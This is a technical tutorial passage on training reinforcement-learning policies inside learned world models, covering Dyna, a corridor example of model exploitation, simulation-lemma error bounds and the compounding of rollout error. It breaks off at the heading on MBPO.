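# Training policies inside learned world models, and how model error limits them

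## What it means to train a policy inside a learned model

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a number, which is the reward. Most of the best-known methods are model-free, meaning they learn from real experience alone, and they need a lot of it. Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that model-free programs such as Rainbow play Atari video games for millions of frames, or many days at normal speed, to reach scores that people reach in minutes. OpenAI's controller for a robot hand needed 100 years of simulated practice to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube.

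Model-based reinforcement learning is meant to reduce how much real experience an agent needs. The agent uses its real experience to fit a world model, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action, and then practises on the model's predictions. This practice requires only computation. However, the model is never exact, so the agent may learn things that are false of the real environment.

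In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an extra module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. They credit David Ha and Schmidhuber with reviving it in 2018 by showing that agents could train entirely inside simulations generated by neural networks. Some researchers now also use "world model" for video generators and general-purpose simulators, but in reinforcement learning the term still usually means only a learned function for the next state and another for the reward.

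### The basic terms

A Markov decision process is the standard formal description of the agent's problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. When the agent sees only part of the state, such as a single camera image, it has to summarize what it has seen so far in a latent state and use that instead.

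The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses its actions. The return is what the policy should maximise: the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later ones discounted,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1, and $1-\gamma$ can be read as the probability that everything ends at the next step. The effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter, is then $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 20 for $\gamma = 0.95$. Murphy shows the effect of $\gamma$ with a row of five cells that has a reward at one end. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent has a reason to move towards the reward only from the cell next to it. With $\gamma = 1$, every action is equally good because the agent will reach the reward eventually whatever it does now. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the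 shortest route is best.

The value function gives the return to expect from each state under a given policy. It obeys a simple relation: the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the state after it. Learning algorithms turn this into an update. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, they nudge the estimate $V(s)$ towards $r + \gamma V(s')$:

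$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. This is bootstrapping: the algorithm lets its own estimate $V(s')$ stand in for all the rewards it has not yet seen. It saves waiting until the end of the trajectory, and it also means that an error in one state's value leaks into the values of the states before it. An actor-critic method learns two things side by side, a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic), and makes an action more likely when it turned out better than the critic expected.

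### The loop

These updates need a state, an action, a reward and a next state. They are computed the same way whether the reward and next state come from the environment or from a model, and every method for training in imagination relies on this.

1. The current policy acts in the real environment, and the agent stores each transition in a growing dataset.
2. The agent fits the world model to the dataset, typically by adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the rewards and next states that really followed.
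3. Starting from some state, often one drawn from the dataset, the policy picks actions and the model predicts their results. The trajectory that comes out is an imagined rollout.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy on the imagined rollouts.
5. The updated policy goes back to the real environment and gathers more data.

Fitting the model once to a fixed dataset and then fully training the policy can fail because of distribution shift, in which the improved policy reaches states that the old policy's data did not cover. Murphy warns that the policy may query the model in these states, where the model's predictions are unreliable, and so learn the wrong thing. Repeating the loop lets the new policy collect data there.

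Training a policy inside a learned model involves two separate optimisations. The model is trained to minimise prediction error on the data, and the policy is trained to maximise return inside the model. Neither directly maximises the policy's return in the real environment, which is the designer's actual goal, but the designer hopes that the two together will achieve it.

### Dyna

Others had already added world models to reinforcement learners when Richard Sutton gave the loop its classic form, Dyna, in the 1990 paper *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*. Dyna runs learning and planning as a single process that alternates between the world and a learned model of it.

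Sutton describes the inner loop in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. The system first decides whether the next experience will be real or hypothetical. It picks a state (the current one, if the experience is real), uses the policy to choose an action, and gets the next state and reward from the world or the model. If the experience was real, it updates the model. In both cases, it then applies the same update to the value function and the policy, and repeats the loop.

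He tested this on a maze, a grid of 6 by 9 cells with barriers, where only reaching the goal gave a reward. The system took 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical steps for each real one. With 100, it had generally found the shortest route by its fourth trip from start to goal. With none, it needed far more trips, because each trip without a model teaches the system only one more step of the route, counting back from the goal. With a model, the system can use hypothetical steps to practice in the middle of the maze, and halfway through its second trip it already had a policy for much of the grid.

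Dyna trains the policy on both real steps and steps simulated by the learned model. Many later systems train only on simulated steps, which makes the policy more vulnerable to the model's errors.

### Training in advance and searching when acting

An agent can also use a world model to plan before each action. It simulates possible futures in the model, scores them, takes the first action of the best one, observes the state it actually reaches, and searches again. Murphy calls this decision-time planning, and calls training a policy on imagined rollouts background planning. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, combines the two by searching before each move and training its policy to imitate the outcome of the search.

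Searching when acting lets the designer change the reward and keep the model, with no policy to retrain, but it is slow. A full search $d$ steps ahead, with $A$ actions and $S$ possible next states, takes on the order of $(S \times A)^d$ evaluations, so practical programs search only a sample of the branches. With a trained policy, the search is replaced by computation during training, and choosing an action takes a single pass through a network. This suits a robot that has to react many times a second.

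Model errors harm both search and policy training, but their effects last longer in a trained policy. A searching agent discards its plan after one step and searches again from the true state, whereas a policy trained on false predictions keeps what it learned until further training removes it.

### A corridor with one wrong number

A small example shows how this happens. An agent starts in cell 2 of a row of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, and can step left or right. Entering cell 0 gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 10 and also ends the episode, but a step right from cell 3 succeeds with probability 0.3. Otherwise, the agent falls through the floor and the episode ends with no reward. Every other step works as intended and gives no reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

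From the start, going left takes two steps and returns $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. Going right returns $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 10 = 2.7$ on average, so going left is better.

Now suppose the agent has tried the rotten step three times and, by luck, got across twice. A model fitted by counting gives that step a success probability of 2/3. The rest of the model is perfect. In this model, going right returns $0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 10 = 6.0$ on average, so a policy trained on imagined rollouts learns to go right. In the real environment, going right returns only 2.7 on average, while the alternative returns 4.5.

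| Cell | Best real return | Imagined return of the model's best policy | Real return of that policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 (go left) | 5.40 (go right) | 2.43 |
| 2 (start) | 4.50 (go left) | 6.00 (go right) | 2.70 |
| 3 | 4.05 (go left) | 6.67 (go right) | 3.00 |

The policy is wrong in all three cells, although the model is wrong about only one transition. Even in cell 1, a single step from a certain 5, it turns round and walks the length of the corridor towards the hole. The inflated value of cell 3 has spread backwards through the others. More practice in the same model would not help, since a million further rollouts would only estimate the false 6.0 more precisely. (A general bound, the simulation lemma, limits how far the imagined and the real return can drift apart for a given model error.)

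With a true probability of 0.3, about 22 learners in 100 will have this kind of bad luck and get across at least twice in three tries. Optimisation makes the problem worse. If the corridor had ten rotten exits, all equally bad and equally far away, and the learner tried each three times, the chance that at least one looked better than the safe exit would be about 91 per cent, and the policy would then choose a rotten exit. Researchers call it model exploitation when a policy gains imagined reward through the model's mistakes. This can happen even if nothing in the policy seeks out errors, because maximising the predicted return tends to select overestimates.

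The corridor also shows that a smaller error does not guarantee a better policy. The agent's choice at the start depends only on whether the model puts the chance of crossing above or below one half, where the two directions are worth the same. A model that puts the chance at 0.55 is off by 0.25 and leads the agent to choose the wrong direction, while a model that puts it at 0 is off by 0.30 but leads the agent to choose the right one.

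If the agent now collects more data, this error tends to correct itself because it is optimistic. The policy keeps trying the rotten step, and repeated falls in the real environment bring the estimate down. A pessimistic error is harder to correct. Suppose the step really worked 80 per cent of the time, but the agent had got across only once in three tries. The model would value going right at 3.0 instead of its true value of 7.2, so the policy would always go left and never collect the data needed to correct the estimate.

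Sutton tested both kinds of error in 1990 by changing the maze after Dyna had learned it. In the first experiment, he blocked the short route after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one, which made the model too optimistic. Two versions of Dyna found the new route after about 800 steps. A third, which learned in a different way, earned almost no reward for the remaining 2,000. So even an optimistic error may lose the learner a lot of reward if it is slow to give up its old policy. In the second experiment, he opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the old route as it was. The only version that found the shortcut had a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time. The bonus also made it keep checking things that had not changed, so it earned slightly less reward while the maze stayed the same.

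These problems were tiny. Every state fit in a table, and the agent could reach all of them. Sutton knew that the difficulty was general, and in the abstract of his 1991 paper, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, he described planning with "probabilistic and ofttimes incorrect world models".

### The question, and four answers

A learned model of a walking robot or a video game has small errors nearly everywhere, so each step of an imagined rollout usually adds an error to the prediction it starts from. Researchers disagree in particular about how long imagined rollouts should be and whether a more accurate model gives a better policy. They have proposed four main methods for training a policy in a model known to be wrong, and some of them can be combined.

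- Keep rollouts short: start each one from a state that the agent really visited, stop after a few steps before the errors pile up, and let the value function stand in for the rest.
- Build an accurate simulator and train wholly inside it, as the Dreamer family of agents does, on the view that a good enough model makes long practice in imagination safe.
- Predict only rewards and values, as MuZero does, and let the model be wrong about anything that has no bearing on a decision.
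- Penalise unfamiliar predictions, by taking reward away wherever the model is unsure of itself, so that its mistakes stop looking profitable.

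## How much a wrong model can cost: the simulation lemma

In the corridor, one badly estimated probability made a route worth 2.7 appear to be worth 6.0. The simulation lemma limits how large such gaps can be, based on the model's largest error on any single step. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, for an algorithm that explores an unknown environment, and researchers have restated it many times since. In its usual form, the limit on the error in a policy's predicted return grows with the square of the effective horizon, so the lemma may guarantee almost nothing about a long task even when the model looks accurate at each step.

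### Measuring how wrong a model is

An error in a predicted reward is a difference between two numbers. An error in a predicted next state takes more care, because the environment and the model each assign a probability to every possible next state. The L1 distance adds up the differences, state by state:

$$\|P-\hat P\|_1=\sum_{s'}\big|P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big|$$

A hat marks the model's quantities. On the corridor's rotten step, the real chances of crossing and falling are 0.3 and 0.7, while the model's are 2/3 and 1/3. Each chance is off by 0.367, so the L1 distance between the two distributions is 0.733.

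The total variation distance is half of that, 0.367, and is easier to interpret because it is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. It ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. Papers use both distances, which is one reason their bounds differ by factors of two.

Here, $\epsilon_T$ is the largest L1 distance between the true and the predicted next state over all states and actions, and $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the expected reward.

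### The lemma and its proof

Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1. The value of any state then lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma=0.99$. For every policy $\pi$ and every starting state $s$, the lemma gives

$$\big|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, reproduce a short proof from Nan Jiang's lecture notes. It needs only the Bellman equation, which relates a state's value to the next state's value. The policy is fixed, so we omit $\pi$ from the notation and write $P(s'\mid s)$ for the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under that policy.

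1. Write the Bellman equation once for the environment and once for the model:

$$V(s)=R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)V(s'),\qquad \hat V(s)=\hat R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s)\hat V(s')$$

2. Subtract one from the other, then add and subtract $\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s)V(s')$. The gap splits into the reward error of this step, the cost of putting the next state in the wrong place, and the gap that already exists at the next state:

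$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\underbrace{R(s)-\hat R(s)}_{\text{reward error}}+\underbrace{\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P-\hat P\big)(s'\mid s)\,V(s')}_{\text{misplaced next state}}+\underbrace{\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s)\big(V-\hat V\big)(s')}_{\text{gap at the next state}}$$

3. Limit the cost of misplacement. Since $P$ and $\hat P$ both sum to 1, subtracting a constant from every $V(s')$ changes nothing. Subtract the midpoint of the range of values, $\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}$. No value is now further than $\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}$ from zero, so the cost is at most $\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)}$.

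4. Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap in any state. An average of gaps cannot exceed the largest one, so

$$\Delta\le\epsilon_R+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)}+\gamma\Delta$$

5. Move $\gamma\Delta$ to the left and divide by $1-\gamma$. The result is the lemma.

The transition error is multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$ in step 3, because landing in the wrong state can lose the agent all of its remaining reward. It is multiplied by the same factor again in step 5, because the error can recur on every later step. A reward error is multiplied only by the factor for recurrence, because it doesn't change which state the agent reaches. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward error of 0.02 can shift a policy's value by at most 2 points out of 100, and a transition error of 0.02 can shift it by at most 99.

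The corridor shows how loose the lemma's limit can be. If we treat every ending as one state, "episode over", the rotten step leads to the same state in the environment and the model. The only error is then in its expected reward, which is 3.0 in reality and 6.67 in the model. Dividing all rewards by 10 brings them into the range from 0 to 1 and makes $\epsilon_R$ equal to 0.367. With $\gamma=0.9$, the lemma's limit is 3.67, ten times the actual gap of 0.367 in cell 3. The limit is this high because it covers the case where the agent repeats the mistake on every step, whereas in the corridor the agent takes the rotten step only once.

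Kearns and Singh proved the lemma in a different form. They showed that if every transition probability and expected reward in the model is within $\alpha$ of the truth, and $\alpha$ is of the order of $(\epsilon/(NTG))^2$, then the model predicts every policy's return to within $\epsilon$. Here $N$ is the number of states, $T$ the horizon and $G$ the largest possible return over $T$ steps. They mainly needed this requirement to be polynomial, because the number of visits it takes to reach that accuracy is then polynomial too.

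They introduced the lemma with an algorithm, Explicit Explore or Exploit, that records where the agent can rely on its model. The algorithm keeps a list of "known" states, in which the agent has tried every action often enough for its estimates to be that accurate, and lumps all other states into a single state with no reward. They prove that such a partial model always contains either a nearly optimal policy or a policy with a good chance of soon reaching an unknown state.

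A neural network has no such record. Its training loss is an average over the data, while $\epsilon_T$ is a maximum over every state and action, including those the agent has never tried. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this maximum is hard to achieve and to assess in practice.

### Averaging the error over the states a policy visits

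Replacing the maximum with an average makes the lemma more useful. By step 2 of the proof, the gap at one state equals the local error plus $\gamma$ times the average gap at the next state. Applying the same equation to that next gap, and then to the one after it, leaves a remainder that shrinks to nothing:

$$V(s_0)-\hat V(s_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\;\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\text{model}}\Big[R(s_t)-\hat R(s_t)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P-\hat P\big)(s'\mid s_t)V(s')\Big]$$

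This is an exact equality. In lecture slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, Jamieson states the simulation lemma in this exact form, written with matrices and with the rewards taken as known. Limiting the misplacement cost as before gives the expectation form:

$$\big|V^\pi(s_0)-\hat V^\pi(s_0)\big|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \hat d^{\,\pi}}\Big[\,|R-\hat R|+\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}\|P-\hat P\|_1\Big]$$

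Here $\hat d^{\,\pi}$ is the distribution of states and actions that $\pi$ visits in the model, with step $t$ weighted by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) proves a version for transition errors alone. Its constant is twice as large because the proof does not subtract the midpoint.

The expectation form is exact in the corridor. Starting from cell 3, the policy takes the rotten step immediately. That step has a weight of 0.1, and the finished episode, where the model is right, has the other 0.9. The weighted average error is 0.0367, and dividing it by $1-\gamma$ gives 0.367, the true gap.

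If step 2 adds and subtracts $\gamma\sum P\hat V$ instead of $\gamma\sum\hat P V$, the average is over the states that the policy visits in the real environment rather than in the model. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) uses a bound of that type. Both versions are valid, but each has a practical drawback. A designer can sample as many of the model's states as they like, but has no real next states to compare the predictions with, and some of the sampled states may be impossible. Real states come with a true next state, but they are available only after the new policy has run.

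The data usually come from an older policy, and neither average is over that policy's states. If the corridor agent had only gone left so far, the model could fit its dataset perfectly and its estimate for the rotten step could still be any number. The average error on the data would be zero, but the error under a policy that goes right could be as large as possible.

Luo and colleagues give a second simulation lemma that adds an explicit charge for the change of policy. It uses the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they agree. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the model's average KL divergence from the truth on the data, and let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the largest KL divergence, in any state, between the new policy and the one that collected the data. With rewards of at most 1,

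$$\big|V^\pi-\hat V^\pi\big|\le\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_m}+\frac{2\sqrt2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}$$

A designer can estimate $\epsilon_m$ from held-out data and compute the divergence between the two policies in any state. But the penalty for changing the policy is so large that, with $\gamma=0.99$, it reaches 100, the maximum possible return, when $\epsilon_\pi$ is only 0.0000125. If the old policy chose evenly between two actions, the new one could choose one of them only 50.25 per cent of the time before the bound stopped guaranteeing anything. Policy improvement normally changes behaviour far more than that. MBPO, the best-known method with short rollouts, is based on bounds of this kind.

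### The policy that is optimal in the model

The lemma compares one policy in two worlds. Training in imagination does something else: it searches for the policy $\hat\pi$ that earns the most in the model. The designer wants to know how much less $\hat\pi$ earns in reality than the best possible policy $\pi^*$. Lobel and Parr answer this by adding and subtracting the model's values for both policies:

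$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}=\underbrace{\big[V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\pi^*}\big]}_{\text{underrating of the best policy}}+\underbrace{\big[\hat V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\hat\pi}\big]}_{\le\,0}+\underbrace{\big[\hat V^{\hat\pi}-V^{\hat\pi}\big]}_{\text{overrating of the chosen policy}}$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no policy beats $\hat\pi$ in the model. Each outer bracket compares one policy's value in the real environment and in the model, so the lemma bounds it. The loss is therefore at most twice the lemma's bound.

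The optimistic and the pessimistic version of the corridor show one outer bracket each. From the start cell, the sums are:

| Model's error | Underrating of the best policy | Model's preference | Overrating of the chosen policy | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too optimistic (2/3 for a true 0.3) | 0 | −1.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Too pessimistic (1/3 for a true 0.8) | 4.2 | −1.5 | 0 | 2.7 |

In a larger problem, a model can overestimate the value of the policy that scores highest in it while underestimating the value of the policy that is actually best. These two errors add up, which explains the factor of two.

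The pessimistic case also shows why evaluating the trained policy is not enough. That policy goes left, and its return is 4.5 both in the model and in the real environment, so comparing the two figures would reveal no error. The loss of 2.7 arises entirely because the model underestimates the return of a better policy that was never run.

Rajeswaran and colleagues find the same difficulty when they treat learning as a game in which one player fits the model to the current policy's data and the other improves the policy in the model. Even if the game reaches a point where the model is accurate on the policy's own data and the policy is nearly optimal in the model, their bound on the loss contains an extra term, $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}$ times the total variation distance between the states that $\pi^*$ visits in reality and those it visits in the model. More data from the current policy may not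 shrink this term. They regard it as unavoidable when the goal is a globally optimal policy, and note that model-free methods have a similar one. One remedy they suggest is to start episodes from a wide range of states, which makes the model accurate over more of the state space.

Rigter and colleagues' corresponding bound adds the model's average error under $\pi^*$ to its average error under $\hat\pi$. Since $\pi^*$ is unknown in advance, they replace both averages with the error under an exploration policy that maximizes the model's average error. The bound therefore holds for every policy and every reward function. Their agent then collects more data in the versions of the environment where it estimates the model's error to be largest. The argument assumes that the latent state captures everything relevant in the agent's history, but a learned encoder may miss some of it.

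Recent work uses the same three brackets outside games and robots. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, a 2026 paper, applies them to a policy chosen in an inaccurate simulator. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applies the argument to machine learning agents that choose among candidate actions by predicting the value of each. If every prediction is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the agent loses at most $2\epsilon$. If the best candidate is also better than the runner-up by more than $2\epsilon$, the agent loses nothing, but confirming this requires knowing the gap between them. In the original corridor, the values of the two directions differ by 1.8, so the agent will choose the better direction with any model whose error on each value is less than 0.9.

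### A bound that no proof can improve

For $\gamma=0.99$ and perfect rewards, the usual lemma limits the gap to 99 when the L1 error is 0.02 and to 495 when it is 0.1. No policy can earn more than 100, so a limit of 495 rules nothing out. Lobel and Parr traced the excess to step 4 of the proof, where the recursion adds another $\epsilon_T$ of misplaced probability at every time step, even after the total exceeds 1.

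Their proof instead tracks the overlap between the real and imagined state distributions, which is the sum over all states of the smaller of the two probabilities. The overlap equals 1 minus the total variation distance, so it is 1 when the distributions agree and 0 when they have no states in common. Both worlds start in the same state, so the overlap begins at 1. From any state, the true and predicted next-state distributions overlap by at least $1-\epsilon_T/2$, so each step preserves at least that fraction of the existing overlap. After $t$ steps, the overlap is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$, which can decay towards zero but never falls below it.

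In the overlapping part, the two worlds are in the same state, and their rewards differ by at most $\epsilon_R$. In the rest, the worst case is a reward of 1 in one world and 0 in the other. The expected rewards at step $t$ therefore differ by at most $1-(1-\epsilon_R)(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$. Discounting and summing over all steps gives

$$\big|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)\big|\le\frac{\epsilon_R+\dfrac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)}}{1-\gamma+\dfrac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2}}$$

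The usual lemma has the same numerator, but divides it by $1-\gamma$ alone.

A pair of two-state worlds attains this limit exactly. In the real world, the agent stays in the state it starts in, and its reward per step is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. The model is the same except that the good state's reward is $1-\epsilon_R$ and the agent moves from it to the bad state with probability $\epsilon_T/2$ on each step. With no reward error, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_T=0.02$, the good state's value is 100 in the real world and $1/(1-0.99\times0.99)$, or about 50.3, in the model, a gap of about 49.7.

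A discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1 per cent chance that the episode ends at each step. In the worst case, the model's error adds to that chance. In this example, it adds another percentage point, which roughly halves the effective horizon.

The last column of the table doubles the tight limit, to cover the loss of a policy that is optimal in the model.

| L1 transition error | Usual limit | Tight limit | Twice the tight limit |
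|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.72 | 9.4 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 | 66.2 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 49.7 | 99.5 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 | 166 |

All figures are for $\gamma=0.99$ with no reward error, out of a maximum of 100. The usual limit nearly matches Lobel and Parr's for very small errors, and they show that it is the best straight-line approximation to theirs near zero. Their improvement matters when the errors are large. Some authors cap the accumulated drift at 1, as *Predict the Reward, Not the World* does for a fixed number of steps. Such a cap would lower the limit of 99 to about 63 in the discounted setting, still well above Lobel and Parr's 49.7.

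Even the tight limit is a weak guarantee. An L1 error of 0.02 means that the model misplaces one per cent of the probability on each step, which would be a good result for most learned models, yet the limit guarantees only that the trained policy loses no more than 99.5 points out of 100. The proof of tightness covers the gap for a single policy and not the doubled figure for the trained policy's loss, so it may be possible to lower the doubled figure. The limit on the gap itself can't be improved without assuming more about the environment.

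### Giving credit for near misses

In a continuous environment, total variation also fails to measure how far a prediction is from the truth. Suppose that a robot arm moves deterministically and that the model predicts its position with an error of a tenth of a millimetre. The true and predicted next positions are different points, so the distributions do not overlap and the L1 error is 2, the worst possible. The tight limit is then 99 out of 100, the same as if the prediction were wrong by several metres.

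A bound can give credit for near misses if nearby states lead to similar futures. The usual way to make this precise is a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a difference between its inputs. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, use such constants to extend an earlier bound by Asadi and colleagues, who had taken the reward function as known. They consider deterministic environments. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ be the largest distance between the predicted and the true next state, $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ the largest reward error, and $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the reward and the policy. The gap between the real and the imagined return is then at most

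$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}+\frac{\gamma\,(1+L_\pi)\,L_r}{1-\gamma g}\;\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}\right],\qquad\text{where } g=(1+L_\pi)\,L_f$$

The reward error has the same coefficient as in the classical lemma, but the coefficient of the dynamics error depends on how much the environment magnifies small displacements. When the imagined state is slightly off, the policy also chooses a slightly different action. Together, these two changes can multiply the displacement by up to $g$ on the next step, before the model adds a new error.

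The formula holds only if $\gamma g<1$, since otherwise the discounted sum of displacements in the proof diverges. With $\gamma=0.99$, displacements must grow by less than about one per cent per step, and the coefficient rises steeply near that threshold. For example, if $L_r=1$, $L_\pi=0.5$ and $L_f=0.5$, each unit of dynamics error can reduce the return by up to 577 units, compared with 100 for a unit of reward error. If $L_f$ is 0.66 instead, the figure for dynamics error is about 7,460.

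Many robotics tasks probably don't meet the condition. Any small tilt in a pole balanced on its end grows, and a foot that lands just short of a step ends up in a very different place from one that lands on it. The bound also lets the policy's reactions only increase the divergence, although a good controller often pushes a displaced system back on course. Timor and colleagues acknowledge that what happens when the condition fails is an open question.

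The inequality held in all 525 configurations tested, each with a known environment, a policy and a deliberately perturbed model. Of these, 150 were synthetic problems built to satisfy the assumptions everywhere. The other 375 were linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems, a textbook class in control theory with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward, which meets the assumption only within a limited region. The median ratio of the bound to the actual gap was about 65 across all configurations, 29 for the control problems and 286 for the synthetic ones.

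In the tightest case of each kind, however, the actual gap came within about 0.1 per cent of the bound, so dividing the bound by 65 does not give a reliable estimate. The experiment also perturbed known systems rather than using learned models, whose errors tend to be largest where data are scarce, so the bound's typical slack for a trained world model could be quite different.

### Using the bounds in practice

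A designer could try to use the lemma in reverse to find out how accurate a model has to be. Suppose the trained policy should lose no more than 5 per cent of the maximum return. With $\gamma=0.99$, the doubled tight limit allows the model to misplace at most 0.026 per cent of the probability on each step, or about one transition in 3,900, in every state and for every action. With $\gamma=0.9$, one in 350 is enough. Hardly anyone could verify either figure for a neural network, but comparing them is useful because it shows how quickly the required accuracy rises with the horizon. Lowering $\gamma$ reduces the required accuracy, but it also changes the task, since the agent then gives less weight to later rewards.

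Even when the numerical value of a bound isn't useful, its form can also guide decisions about data. Timor and colleagues used their bound to derive a rule for splitting a budget between samples of the dynamics and samples of the reward. The split matters because the two errors may fall at very different rates as data is added. In a synthetic environment made of small random networks, ten times as much data cut the average squared reward error about ninefold but the average squared dynamics error by only 22 per cent.

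With the Lipschitz constants, the rule overstated the best ratio of dynamics samples to reward samples by a median factor of nearly 2,000 across 30 control problems. With the measured sensitivity of the policy's value to each kind of error in their place, the median discrepancy was only about 5 per cent on a separate set of nonlinear test problems. So the structure of the rule was sound, and the error came from the worst-case constants. Measuring the sensitivities means evaluating the policy in perturbed models, which may be impractical for a large system.

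None of these bounds shows which of two models will produce the better policy. In the corridor, the model with the smaller error had the smaller bound, but it produced the policy that went the wrong way. A large bound also doesn't prove that a policy will fail, because the model's errors may be in states the policy never enters or may not change the ranking of the options.

For a particular system, a direct test is more informative than a bound. The designer can run the trained policy in the real environment and compare its return with the imagined one. This measures how much the model overestimates the chosen policy's return, which is the part of the loss that grows when a policy exploits the model's mistakes. Measuring how much the model underestimates the best policy's return is harder, because it requires trying actions that the model predicts will do poorly.

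## The case for short rollouts: prediction errors grow with every step

The longer an imagined rollout runs, the more its return can drift from the real one. The first step can start from a real state that the agent visited, and the model learned to make one-step predictions from such states. The second step starts from the model's own output, which is already slightly wrong and may not be a possible state. This is the main reason for stopping after a few steps and using the value function to estimate the rest of the return.

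### How fast the errors compound

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, derived a limit on this growth. Take a deterministic environment $f$, a model $\hat f$ and a fixed sequence of actions. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the true state $s_k$ and the predicted state $\hat s_k$ after $k$ steps, and let $\varepsilon$ be the model's largest one-step error. Let $L$ be the environment's Lipschitz constant, the most that one step can magnify a distance. Adding and subtracting $f(\hat s_k)$ splits the next error in two:

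$$e_{k+1}=\|\hat f(\hat s_k)-f(s_k)\|\;\le\;\underbrace{\|\hat f(\hat s_k)-f(\hat s_k)\|}_{\text{new error, at most }\varepsilon}+\underbrace{\|f(\hat s_k)-f(s_k)\|}_{\text{inherited error, at most }L\,e_k}$$

Each step multiplies the inherited error by at most $L$ and adds at most $\varepsilon$. Both rollouts start in the same state, so $e_0=0$ and

$$e_k\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{k-1})$$

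For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the limits are:

| $L$ | 1 step | 15 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.079 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 11.6 |

With $L=0.9$, old errors shrink almost as fast as the model adds new ones, so the total never exceeds 0.1. With $L=1$, errors simply add up. With $L=1.1$, the upper bound on the total error after 50 steps is more than a thousand times the one-step error.

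The last row also shows why a better model may not help much. To be as accurate at 50 steps as it is now at 15, the model would need a one-step error about 37 times smaller, compared with 3.3 times smaller when $L=1$. Where the environment magnifies small differences, as in balancing or walking robots, shortening the rollout is far easier than improving the model.

For random environments, Asadi and colleagues measure the error with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. They also prove that $L$ can be the smaller of the environment's constant and the model's. A designer can therefore lower the limit by forcing the model to be smooth, but a model that is too smooth for its environment will have a larger $\varepsilon$.

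The formula gives the worst-case error, which deterministic linear systems can reach. In many other systems the errors partly cancel, and physical constraints, such as a joint's limited range of motion, also limit how wrong a prediction can be. So long rollouts can produce large errors, but how large depends on the task.

### MBPO: many short branches from real states

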